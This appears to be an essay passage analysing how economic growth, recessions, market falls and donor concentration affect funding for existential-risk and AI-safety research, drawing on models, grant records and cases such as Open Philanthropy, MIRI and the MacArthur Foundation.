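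A small change to the model shows what a recession might do. Suppose that people consume 90% of output and spend 10% on safety, and that output briefly falls by 5% while the dangerous technologies remain. With the simulation's values, the planner cuts consumption by 4% and safety spending by 14%. The hazard rises by only about 2%, say from 0.1% to 0.102% a year. But the model assumes that the planner can buy the same safety again as soon as output recovers, while a research team that has broken up takes longer to replace.

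### What changed from the first version

Aschenbrenner (2019), a first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled the economy in more detail, with a consumption sector and a safety sector that each had their own workers, scientists and stock of ideas. The hazard rose with the total output of consumption goods and fell with the total output of safety goods, such as equipment that keeps a dangerous virus inside a laboratory.

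If both sectors grew at the same rate and safety goods were more powerful than consumption goods, the hazard would fall even if society never raised the share of its resources that went to safety. If consumption goods were more powerful, a fixed share would not be enough, but society could still survive by moving people into safety work, provided the imbalance was moderate. If the imbalance was too large and new ideas became hard to find too quickly, catastrophe was unavoidable.

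Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the later paper replaces the safety sector with a single decision about how much output to withhold. The later paper also takes the growth of technology as given, whereas the draft derived it from the work of scientists. The new version is much easier to solve and yields the simple condition on γ, but it is less informative about research. In the draft, a rising value of life could draw scientists as well as money into safety, and under some conditions the share of scientists working on consumption technology fell towards zero. In the later model, a planner can buy safety immediately, without first training anyone.

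The philosopher David Thorstad criticised a 2020 version for tying the danger to consumption. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of his argument, explains that the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, in which case a society that consumes less is not necessarily safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their new model withstands the criticism, and it does let the hazard rise directly with technology. They also consider whether the danger comes from developing new technologies, and find that the Kuznets curve can still hold in that case if safety measures are powerful enough.

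That answers only part of Thorstad's objection. In both cases the planner can bring the hazard as close to zero as desired by giving up enough output. This is plausible for a dangerous industrial process, which a government can close down, but less plausible for the knowledge of how to make a pandemic virus, which others can still use after a government has banned it.

The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) keeps the wealth effect as one of two ways growth can lower risk. The other is that growth brings forward technical solutions, which could help even if governments never became more willing to pay for safety.

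### Safety as a public good

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that standard models lead societies to put more weight on safety over time, and that this seems consistent with the data. The clearest data, however, are on health and everyday hazards. As people grow richer, they buy safer cars and more medical care, and they get most of the benefit themselves. Protection against extinction, by contrast, is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it.

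In an online comment on Aschenbrenner's paper, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that its model treats policy as a choice that all of humanity makes together, which assumes away nearly all of the difficulty. A planner acting for everyone would spend nothing on nuclear weapons for use in war. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, such a planner would have paid for enough surveillance and protective equipment to stop Covid-19 early. Real governments bought the weapons and did not pay for enough protection. Even the largest country contains only a small fraction of the people its safety spending protects, and its politicians care more about their time in office than about the distant future.

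Shulman's objection combines free-riding and conflict, which weaken the luxury argument to different degrees. To isolate free-riding, suppose ten equal countries each cause a tenth of the hazard, and each government cares only about its own citizens. A government that restricts consumption bears the whole loss but removes only its own share of the hazard. With u(c) = 1 − 1/c, α = 1 and the value of the future held fixed, technology would have to be about 3.2 times as advanced before any government began restricting consumption as it would under a single planner. At 2% annual growth, that would take another 58 years, and the hazard would peak at more than three times the level the planner would allow. Greater wealth would still lead to safety, but later and after a more dangerous period.

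*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) finds a similar result for competitors racing to build AI. If racing raises their consumption, they eventually grow rich enough that they stop racing, though the outcome is often still worse than it could be. The paper is a draft and carries limited weight, but it suggests that free-riding alone does not necessarily refute the luxury argument.

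Conflict is a more serious problem. A government that fears conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich its people are, and growing richer gives it more to defend. Shulman concludes, in a passage of his comment discussed under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that if such problems remain unsolved, "the level of consumption is not key". The Cold War supports his conclusion. The United States was among the richest countries when it built up its nuclear arsenal, and both superpowers made their deepest cuts when their rivalry eased, which politics explains better than income does.

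Trammell and Aschenbrenner come closest to replying in the conclusion to their 2024 paper, where they say that their policy results assume policy is optimal, and that the benefit of growth could shrink or even reverse if it is not. They also cite work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still claim that growth speeds up safety efforts to the extent that governments weigh consumption against safety, or eventually will. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether governments will do so. Growiec and Prettner likewise warn that a lack of coordination could prevent the hazard from ever starting to fall.

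In *The economics of human extinction*, a 2026 University of Tasmania lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh adds several reasons why governments underinvest in safety. Future generations have the most to lose but cannot vote or buy insurance. Companies can sell a more capable technology, but much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to their rivals. Voters can see a government respond to a disaster, but a government that prevents one has nothing to show them.

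Leigh also reports the economist Charles Jones's estimates of how much it would be worth spending to reduce existential risk from AI, which suggest how large the shortfall might be. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no value. In his main self-interested version, the figure is more than 8%. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion, while recorded philanthropy for AI and biological risk was roughly $630 million in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the gap because governments and companies also spend money on safety, but even several times the philanthropic total would be far below 1% of GDP.

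Even if people *should* be willing to pay a lot for safety, they may not do so. If Jones is right, the richest countries already have good selfish reasons to spend hundreds of times more than donors do. They have not done so, which suggests that income is not the main obstacle. Ignorance could be part of the explanation, since voters will not pay to reduce a risk they have never considered. Research might help inform them.

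### When protection becomes more expensive

The luxury argument also depends on how the price of safety changes. In 2012 Shulman compared natural risks with those people create. A large asteroid would destroy more wealth in a richer world, but finding and deflecting one need not cost much more, and better technology may make it cheaper. So even a society that cared only about people alive today would eventually find protection worth buying. Donors who cared about future generations could make that happen some years sooner.

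This fits the history of asteroid surveys fairly well, since Congress and NASA acted without relying on any large private fortune. But rising incomes cannot be the main reason the programme's budget grew after 2009, because it grew far faster than the American economy.

Shulman thought the cost of protection against risks that people create might rise as fast as the economy, or faster. Economic progress makes it easier to build nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and harmful AI systems. Banning a dangerous technology also costs more when the industry that uses it is larger. For example, if a restriction removes a tenth of an industry's output, its cost rises from 0.1% to 1% of national income when the industry grows from 1% to 10% of the economy. The absolute cost rises even more if the economy as a whole also grows.

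Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result can hold under the milder form of Shulman's worry, because the cost of safety in their model already rises in step with the economy. In their simulation, halving the hazard from a starting point of full consumption always takes 29% of potential output. But if protection became steadily less effective as technology advanced, β might no longer exceed α, and growing willingness to pay for safety would not be enough.

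*Optimal existential risk reduction investment* (Branwen, 2014) considers when a society should start spending to reduce existential risk. Its model weighs this spending against economic growth and tentatively supports raising it gradually as wealth grows, because a richer and better-informed society would be more able to deal with threats when they appeared. This approach is sensible for risks that stay about the same, such as asteroid impacts, but more dangerous for risks that grow with the economy, since the society may face the worst of them before it has spent much on protection.

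### Rich societies and rich donors

The models offer little support for the idea that billionaires give to existential-risk research because safety is a luxury. The planner in these models buys safety on behalf of everyone it protects, whereas a donor pays the whole cost of a gift and personally receives only a tiny part of the benefit.

Suppose a donor consumes $2 million a year, 1,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. With u(c) = 1 − 1/c, each year of the donor's life is worth 999 times their annual consumption, or about $2 billion. If their remaining life is worth 30 such years, it is worth about $60 billion. A $1 million gift would then be worthwhile on purely selfish grounds only if it lowered the donor's own chance of dying in a catastrophe by at least 1 in 60,000. If the risk of dying in a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the gift would have to remove about 1.7%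 of one year's risk for the entire world. A donor might believe that an exceptional project could do this, but it would be a remarkable result for a typical research grant.

Donors give out of surplus wealth, so if they didn't fund research, they would be more likely to fund a hospital, a museum or a political campaign, leave a larger inheritance, or keep their shares than to consume more. A model of consumption and safety cannot predict how someone will choose among these options, and even this calculation treats the gift as a sacrifice of consumption, as the models do.

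Other models cover individual donors, but assume that the donor already wants to reduce the risk. *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction*, which summarises a master's thesis, models an immortal philanthropist who wants to maximise humanity's expected lifespan. She spends nothing and lets her fund earn interest until it reaches a certain size. The planner also spends nothing at first, but that is because people are poor and want to consume, whereas the philanthropist waits because her investments will let her do more later.

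The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* studies the same choice for donors concerned about highly capable AI and concludes that these donors should probably be spending more now. Waiting is less attractive if the danger may arrive within a few years. Such models can help committed donors plan, but they do not explain why only some rich people make that commitment.

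Very few of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires fund existential-risk research, so wealth alone does not explain such gifts. Income probably matters because it lets donors act on a concern they acquired in some other way. Economists can estimate a society's willingness to pay for safety from its medical spending and the wages it offers for dangerous jobs. No comparable measure would have predicted Jaan Tallinn's gifts, which began after he spent most of a year reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays.

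## How recessions and market falls reach research budgets

Tallinn gave because an argument persuaded him, but the economy still affects how much donors have and when they can give it. A recession is a broad fall in output and employment, while a market fall is a drop in the price of shares or other assets. Both happened in 2008, but in 2022 technology shares collapsed while American unemployment stayed close to a fifty-year low. Existential-risk research gets most of its private money from people who own shares, so a market fall could hurt it more than a recession.

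### Routes from a downturn to a research post

Households can cut their giving within months of a downturn. Someone who loses a job can cancel a monthly donation the same week, and someone whose bonus shrinks can skip a December donation. But most people keep their jobs even in a bad recession, so a charity with thousands of donors usually loses only a modest share of its income. The loss is less predictable for a charity with only thirty donors, and could be much larger or zero.

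A single shareholding can lose value far faster than wages do. Many founders keep most of their wealth in the company they started, because selling shares would bring a large tax bill and reduce their control. On 3 February 2022, shares in Meta, the source of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, fell by 26%. A donor's giving need not fall as quickly, since someone who gives away 5% of their wealth a year can give away 10% for a while. But a donor can also stop giving immediately, which makes this route the hardest to predict.

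Foundations with diversified investments react more slowly. US law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of the average value of its investments each year, with until the end of the following year to do so. Some foundations also base their budgets on a three-year average of their assets. A crash may therefore take one to three years to fully affect their grants.

Most university endowments base their payouts on an average of their value over several years, which should delay any cut. But the economist Jeffrey Brown and three colleagues found that after large losses, American universities reduced payouts by more than their own rules implied. Universities find it hard to dismiss professors, so they tend to save money by leaving open posts unfilled, often from the next academic year. Someone who finishes a doctorate during a hiring freeze may leave the field even if no existential-risk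 funder has cut its grants.

Government budgets usually fall last. Tax revenue drops early in a recession, but governments can borrow, and some spend more on research to support employment. Cuts tend to follow a few years later, when ministers want to bring debt down.

### Why new applicants lose most

Suppose a fund has $1 billion, with $800 million in one company's shares and $200 million in cash and bonds. It spends 5% of its assets a year, or $50 million. It has already promised $40 million of next year's budget to existing grantees, which leaves $10 million for new applicants.

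The share price then falls by 60%. The shares are now worth $320 million and the whole fund $520 million, 48% less than before. The fund's 5% budget is therefore $26 million, which is $14 million less than it has already promised. Even if it breaks its own rule and honours all its promises, it has no money for new applicants.

Averaging assets over three years softens this a little. The table is based on the assumptions that the share price stays low, the old promises fall from $40 million to $25 million and then $10 million, and investment returns replace whatever the fund spends.

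| Year after the fall | Already promised | Budget from current assets | Left for new grants | Budget from three-year average | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40m | $26m | $0 | $42m | $2m |
| 2 | $25m | $26m | $1m | $34m | $9m |
| 3 | $10m | $26m | $16m | $26m | $16m |

Someone who needs a first grant in year one is unlucky in their timing. By the third year the fund has more uncommitted money than it had before the crash, but its existing grantees will want much of it for renewals.

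Spreading the investments helps more. If the fund had held only $200 million in the falling share and the rest in assets that kept their value, it would still have $880 million. Its budget would be $44 million, leaving $4 million for new applicants, so a 12% fall in assets would still cut new grants by 60%.

A donor can also keep spending and accept that the money will run out sooner. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, gives figures for a donor who plans to spend everything. With returns of 5% a year after inflation, spending 8% of the original capital each year uses it up in about 20 years. If the donor loses 40% of the capital at the start and keeps spending the same dollar amount, the money lasts a little under ten years. Grantees would see no change at first, but the field's funding would end about a decade earlier.

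### The 2008–09 recession

The S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 38% in 2008, during the country's deepest recession since the 1930s. Charitable giving fell much less. Rob Reich and Christopher Wimer of Stanford University estimate that total American giving fell by about 7% in 2008 and a further 6% in 2009, after inflation. Foundations lost about 17% of their assets in 2008, according to the Foundation Center. Their grants still rose that year and fell by only about 2% in 2009, so the delays in foundations' budgets appear to have cushioned grants roughly as intended.

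The Singularity Institute is an example from inside the field during the same years. It was small, had no endowment, and relied largely on gifts from technology investors, so a recession could plausibly have cut its funding quickly. *SIAI* (2011), titled with the institute's initials, is an independent review of its tax filings published on LessWrong. The table combines the review's findings with other records of the institute's income.

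| Year | Result | Money received, held or lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Surplus | Year-end assets of $165,284, which the next filing gave as $95,105 |
| 2006 | Surplus | Donations began to rise sharply; Peter Thiel matched gifts up to $100,000 |
| 2007 | Surplus | Three donors gave $323,000 between them |
| 2008 | Deficit | The annual conference began charging for entry |
| 2009 | Surplus | About $432,000 in gifts and $195,000 from the conference; $118,803 stolen |

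The institute's only deficit between 2002 and 2009 came in 2008, during the recession, but higher spending explains it better than a collapse in giving does. *SIAI* attributes the deficit to the institute having collected more than it needed in 2007 and spent the excess the following year. Donations grew steadily over the period, but costs rose too, including a 20% increase in Yudkowsky's salary in 2008. The institute also spent more in 2008 than in 2009, although it did more in 2009.

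The explanation is not conclusive. Peter Thiel gave $125,000 in 2007, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, and these three gifts made up most of the institute's donations. If one of these donors had given in January instead of December, the accounts would have changed by more than the recession was likely to change them. Donations might also have grown faster in a better economy.

In 2009, someone stole $118,803 from the institute, which pressed criminal charges. The institute's income exceeded its ordinary spending that year, but the theft reduced its year-end assets, so anyone who looked only at assets could easily have blamed the economy. A 13% drop in gifts, roughly the national fall over two years, would have cost the institute about $56,000, less than half the amount stolen.

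In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute said it spent around $500,000 a year. At that rate, the stolen money would have funded almost three months of work. The institute's reserves could not cover a year of spending, so losing Thiel's donations would probably have hurt it more than either the theft or the recession did.

The institute's costs were at least easy to adjust. Its four full-time employees earned about $226,000 a year between them, and its programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month, mostly for room and board. The institute could have shrunk that programme within weeks. A university centre with three-year contracts would have found it much harder to cut spending that quickly.

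The Singularity Institute was also recruiting supporters through LessWrong, which began in 2009, and this may have hidden any effect of the recession. The matching drive in the winter of 2010–11, when American unemployment was above 9%, relied partly on LessWrong readers. A charity whose audience is doubling can do well in a recession even if each supporter gives less. The institute is therefore a poor guide to how a recession would affect a mature field whose donors are mostly giving already.

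The Oxford Martin School's first grants supported the Future of Humanity Institute through the whole recession. If they had ended in 2008, the institute would have been looking for money at the worst time in decades.

### The fall in technology shares in 2022

The market fall of 2022 matches the worked example much more closely than 2008 did. By the end of October 2022, Meta's share price had fallen by more than 70% since the start of the year, and the price of bitcoin by more than half. The field's largest funder depended heavily on one company's founder, and there was no deep recession to make the effects of the market fall harder to isolate.

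Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, reported in July that the assets available to Open Philanthropy had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021. They therefore raised the *bar* for global health work, which is the lowest estimated benefit per dollar that Open Philanthropy would fund. The new bar was roughly 1,100 to 1,200 times the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

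When a funder raises its bar for grants, some kinds of work are affected much more than others. Berger and Favaloro compare a charity that distributes bed nets with one that looks for new malaria treatments. The net charity's first $10 million might do 1,100 times as much good as the benchmark and its second $10 million 1,000 times as much, because it can do nearly the same work in another district. The research charity's first $10 million might do 2,000 times as much good as the benchmark and its second only 500 times as much, because there are too few specialists to hire. If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050 times the benchmark, the net charity loses half its money, while the research charity loses nothing because its second $10 million was already below the bar.

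The numbers are illustrative, but Open Philanthropy's actual decisions followed the same pattern. It had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities recommended by GiveWell, but gave $350 million. These charities do mostly scalable health work. GiveWell, with less income than it had hoped for, planned to raise its own funding bar from 6 times to 10 times the value of giving cash to very poor people. Open Philanthropy announced no increase in the bar for existential-risk grants that summer.

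*Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value in 2022, but its grants rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million. Open Philanthropy had originally planned to double its grants to about $800 million. The shortfall of about $150 million is about the same size as the cut to its GiveWell allocation. These are round figures, but they suggest that global health absorbed nearly all of the immediate loss.

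Open Philanthropy funded research on catastrophic risks through what it called its *longtermist* programmes, which were intended to benefit the distant future as well as the present. According to Berger, a lack of good projects had limited this spending more than a lack of money had. The crash therefore mostly removed money that these programmes were not yet ready to use. They "significantly expanded" their grants during 2022.

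Grants had risen by more than 60% while assets nearly halved, so annual spending as a share of year-end assets had roughly tripled, a rate that could not continue for long. In the autumn Open Philanthropy decided to reconsider how it divided money between global health and longtermist work. The longtermist programmes had by then grown enough to use more money, and each extra dollar for one side now more directly reduced what was left for the other.

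In November 2022, the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist funding commitments. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, gave three reasons for raising its standard for grants: the loss of FTX's money, the fall in Meta's shares and the growing number of people seeking funding. The pause lasted until about the end of December.

To set the new bar, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months and sorted them into tiers. Grants in the top four tiers, about 40% of the total by value, would still qualify. Another 30% or so, in the fifth tier, would qualify under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of the share of that spending that would qualify.

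Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, rather than fall by 45%, because so many good projects no longer had another funder. Some money would move from weaker old projects to stronger new ones. He also expected to end funding for more organisations than usual, though with time for them to plan. The stable total made little difference to groups just below the new bar.

The market fall's contribution is impossible to calculate because all three pressures arrived before Open Philanthropy set the new bar, but the order of events offers some evidence. Ten months of falling share prices led to a higher bar for global health, while longtermist grants still grew. The pause came after a second large funder failed. Without that failure, Open Philanthropy might still have raised the longtermist bar, but probably later and by less. This evidence comes from Open Philanthropy's own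 accounts, which cover grants but not the applicants who gave up or planned smaller projects.

Its assets later recovered about half of what they had lost. Organisations that could wait for a grant were better placed than those that needed one that winter.

### Cryptocurrency gifts

Cryptocurrency can make a charity's income even more erratic. MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, lists ten donors who have each given at least $500,000. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes two as anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Two others are Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency systems.

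The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised less than expected in a fundraiser shortly before the pandemic, partly because donors' cryptocurrency had lost value. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists several other causes: MIRI had stopped publishing much of its research, some donors were bunching several years' gifts together for tax reasons, and others had left well-paid jobs to work on existential risk themselves. The weak market may therefore explain anywhere from a minor part of the shortfall to most of it.

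During the boom of 2021, MIRI received two gifts worth $20 million in total. The larger was $15.6 million in a token called MakerDAO, with a spending limit of $2.5 million a year that spread the money over at least six years. The rest came from Buterin in ether, Ethereum's currency, which lost more than half its value between the gift in May 2021 and October 2022. A charity would have suffered that loss alongside its donors unless it had sold such a gift on arrival.

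MIRI's income was only $1.53 million in 2024, though technology shares and cryptocurrency both had a very good year, and it spent $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. It could spend that much because it still had $16.5 million in assets, or about $15 million after debts, which would cover roughly 28 months of spending. Its income therefore did not follow the market year by year. A few large gifts in a boom paid for several quieter years, which suits a charity only if it does not expand to match its best year.

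### Public money

Governments can borrow in a slump, so they are a plausible alternative to donors. In 2009, with private giving falling, the American stimulus law gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH) over $10 billion extra and the National Science Foundation (NSF) $3 billion. NASA's small asteroid programme grew tenfold between 2009 and 2014, during the weak recovery. But automatic spending cuts took about 5% from the NIH budget in 2013. Britain froze its main science budget in cash terms for four years from 2010, so inflation reduced its value. A scientist who relied on public grants might have had an easier time during the recession than after it.

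Public funders can also withdraw money they have promised, as the UK did in 2021. After the pandemic had shrunk the economy, the government cut foreign aid from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income, so the aid budget became a smaller share of a smaller income. That budget had been paying for a good deal of research on infectious disease and other problems of poorer countries. UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the research councils, was left with £125 million of aid money for the coming year, £120 million less than its existing commitments. It told universities to reduce or end projects already under way. The fund in the worked example could draw on its capital, but a research council has to stay within the annual budget that ministers give it.

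The new government institutes for AI safety have not yet been through a serious recession. Britain's institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, roughly a quarter of what Coefficient Giving reported for technical AI safety and related work that year. That is enough to employ researchers whom donors would otherwise have to support. In the United States, Congress set aside at most $10 million for the equivalent body in 2024. In 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness. Changes in priorities like these could prevent researchers from studying a particular risk even if they keep their jobs.

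The largest recent threat to public research money came from the Trump administration and had little to do with the economy. In 2025, while American output and share prices were rising, the administration cancelled more than 1,500 NSF grants, then asked Congress to cut the agency's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion and NIH's by roughly 40%. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, it gave NSF about $8.75 billion, a cut of around 3%, and NIH about $48.7 billion, slightly more than before.

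Those totals do not reflect a good deal of disruption. Cancelled grants do not restart automatically when Congress passes a budget months later, and several leading American universities froze hiring in 2025 because they feared losing federal money. Few of the affected projects were specifically about existential risk, but the hiring freezes closed off ordinary academic jobs to people who might have worked on it, much as an endowment crash would have.

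Pandemic preparation suffered more directly. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Such vaccines are among the fastest to design against a new virus, but the department argued that they protected poorly against respiratory infections and said it would support other kinds. Replacing the lost funding would have taken more than seven years of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants at their 2025 level.

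## What follows when a few donors supply most of the money

The American health department ended those vaccine projects while the economy was growing, because its new leaders had turned against the technology. A private donor can also change its mind and stop funding a research field, even in a growing economy. How much the field loses depends on how much of its money came from that donor and whether anyone else replaces that money.

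### Measuring concentration

Donor concentration is the degree to which a field's income comes from a few givers. The simplest measure is the largest donor's share. A fuller one is the sum of the squared shares, which economists also use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. Suppose four donors supply 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of a field's income. The largest share is 60%, and the sum of squares is

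0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42

The figure of 0.42 is roughly the chance that two dollars picked at random from the field's income came from the same donor. Dividing 1 by 0.42 gives about 2.4, so the field is as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal donors, although it has four. If the largest donor still gave 60%, the equivalent number would be 1.9 if one other donor supplied the remaining 40%, and 2.7 if forty people gave 1% each.

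Relying on a few donors makes a large loss of funding more likely, even though the average loss stays the same. Suppose each donor independently has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. Every field then loses 10% of its income on average. But a field that gets 60% of its income from one donor has a 10% chance of losing more than half of its income that year, while a field with ten equal donors has about a 1 in 7,000 chance. Real donors are not fully independent, since a market crash can hit many of them at once, so the risk to the second field is higher than this estimate.

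The table applies both measures to Manifund's figures for AI-safety philanthropy.

| Data used | Largest funder's share | Sum of squared shares | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025, with Coefficient Giving's own lower figure of $351m | 69% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2025, with the British government's AI institute added | 63% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2026, expected | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
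| 2026, expected, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 0.42 | 2.4 |

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in every row. In the first row, its share contributes 0.52 to the sum and the other seven funders with recorded giving add a combined 0.02, so errors in the smaller funders' figures would hardly change the sum.

The field looks less concentrated in 2026, but about half of the improvement comes from the OpenAI Foundation, and Manifund's figure of $250 million for the foundation's AI-safety giving is only an estimate. According to an earlier edition of the bulletin, from July 2026, the other big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and public interest in AI had not yet brought in many new donors. Announced money does not always arrive. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund found little sign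 of the money, and the claim is no longer on the foundation's website.

These shares are calculated by funder, and funders don't correspond exactly to donors. Longview Philanthropy, the second-largest funder in 2025, mostly advises rich people on where to give, so its $60 million came from several fortunes. Some of Dustin Moskovitz's money also reaches the field through funds that Manifund counts separately. Manifund's figures cover only philanthropy for AI, so they don't measure how concentrated funding is for other risks.

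### How Open Philanthropy became the dominant funder

In February 2014, the field had very little money for a few donors to dominate. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a brief review based mainly on conversations with two researchers, found a few small organisations working on such risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The largest were the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, at about $1.1 million each.

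The review suggested that the subject might suit a philanthropist because governments and companies had little incentive to work on it. A donor with billions could become the largest funder of such a field without outbidding anyone.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. Its staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures usually paid for them. Open Philanthropy treated AI as a priority from about 2016, and its grants soon exceeded the whole field's 2014 budget. In 2017 it gave $16 million to a health-security centre at Johns Hopkins University and $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

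The collapse of FTX in late 2022 removed Open Philanthropy's nearest rival. In early 2024, Benjamin Todd spoke to more than 25 people, mostly senior managers and researchers, about the state of the field. He reported in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) that funding had become "even more dramatically concentrated" under Open Philanthropy. He thought $1 billion in an independent foundation might be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy.

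A reader objected that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy was choosing its grants very badly. Todd replied that grants often differ more than tenfold in how much good they do, and that any team has blind spots. If Open Philanthropy had $20 billion, then for every twenty grants it made, an independent foundation with $1 billion would need to find only one good grant it had missed. If those missed grants were on average twice as effective as Open Philanthropy's weakest ones, the new foundation's money would do twice as much good. Todd also expected talented people to avoid a field where their careers depended on a small group of decision-makers.

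Other readers doubted that a small new foundation could find such grants consistently without spending a lot on staff. They also pointed out that if Open Philanthropy expected the new foundation to fund a project, it would put its own money elsewhere, and the new foundation would be paying for work that would have gone ahead anyway. Todd accepted that this would limit the benefit.

On Todd's figures, the new foundation would hold about 5% of the two funders' combined assets, raising the equivalent number of equal-sized funders only from 1.0 to 1.1. It could protect the field from Open Philanthropy's mistakes in a few areas, but not from the loss of its funding. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has publicly called for more funders in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*.

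### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides one fortune

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from Jaan Tallinn, who has been its largest funder. Tallinn doesn't pick most of the grants himself. He uses a method called the S-process, short for simulation process, which he developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. In outline:

1. An applicant first asks for a quick award called a speculation grant. About 40 people can approve these, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. An applicant who gets one is guaranteed a place in the main round.
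2. Tallinn agrees on a panel of recommenders to read the applications.
3. For each application, a recommender enters the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless. The software draws a falling line or curve between them.
4. The recommenders read each other's notes, discuss them and revise their numbers.
5. Tallinn reviews the notes and discussions, then enters the same kind of numbers for each recommender.
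6. The software hands out the money $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender whose next dollar Tallinn values most, and then to the application whose next dollar that recommender values most.
7. Tallinn can adjust the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* says that funders always have the final say.

Suppose Tallinn has $1 million and two recommenders, Ann and Ben. He values Ann's first dollar at 10 and Ben's at 5, and both values fall in a straight line to zero at $1 million. Ann directs the first $500,000, because until then her next dollar is worth more than Ben's first. The software then keeps the values of their next dollars equal by giving Ben $2 for every $1 it gives Ann. Ann ends up directing about $667,000 and Ben about $333,000.

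Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund don't vote, so one enthusiastic recommender can be enough for a project to be recommended. The fund says the process favours projects that "at least one recommender is excited to fund" over projects that excite every recommender. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how far that round's twelve recommenders, who were split into three groups, differed. The "Freedom" group recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, the main group recommended $46,000, and the "Fairness" group recommended nothing, for a total of $1,607,000. Two of the main group's members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, ran MIRI, so the split may partly reflect an effort to avoid conflicts of interest, which arise because the field is so small that the people best able to judge an application often work for an applicant.

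In the same round, Tallinn offered about 28% of the $34.33 million as matching pledges, which an organisation can collect only by raising money from others. Matching pledges made up 87% of the money offered to MIRI. The fund hopes this will broaden its grantees' support, though an organisation that fails to find other donors also loses the matching money.

The S-process spreads judgement among many people, but Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round. Moskovitz joined him for the main round of 2026 and is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended, according to Manifund. The fund now depends less on Tallinn, but almost half of the round's money comes from Moskovitz, whose fortune already supplies most of the field's funding.

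The funders' final say has also had practical effects. The fund's operating company admitted in September 2026 that it had not gone ahead with some applications its evaluators recommended. In October the funders withdrew the unpaid part of a grant to an independent researcher because of his public statements.

### When a large donor leaves

The MacArthur Foundation began funding work on international security in the mid-1980s. By the late 2010s it was giving about $15 million a year to work on nuclear weapons. By a common estimate, this was roughly a third of all private money for the subject, and closer to half in some years. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field, and it made its last grants over the next two years or so. An outside evaluation had found no clear path to its ambitious goal of ending the production and stockpiling of material for nuclear weapons.

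American share prices rose by about 27% in 2021, so the foundation was not short of money. During the recession in 2009, total grants from American foundations fell by only about 2%. One board's change of strategy therefore cut the nuclear field's private funding by a far larger share than the worst recession in decades cut foundation grants overall.

Other donors seem to have replaced little of MacArthur's nuclear funding. The common estimate for private nuclear funding before MacArthur left is about $47 million a year, and Todd put the total in early 2024 at perhaps $30 million. The difference is close to what MacArthur had been giving, although the later figure may simply be the earlier one with MacArthur's grants subtracted. MacArthur did not reverse its decision after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought nuclear war back into the news. Its grantees did have a couple of years'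 notice, and many were universities and large think tanks that could keep staff employed by moving them to projects unrelated to nuclear weapons.

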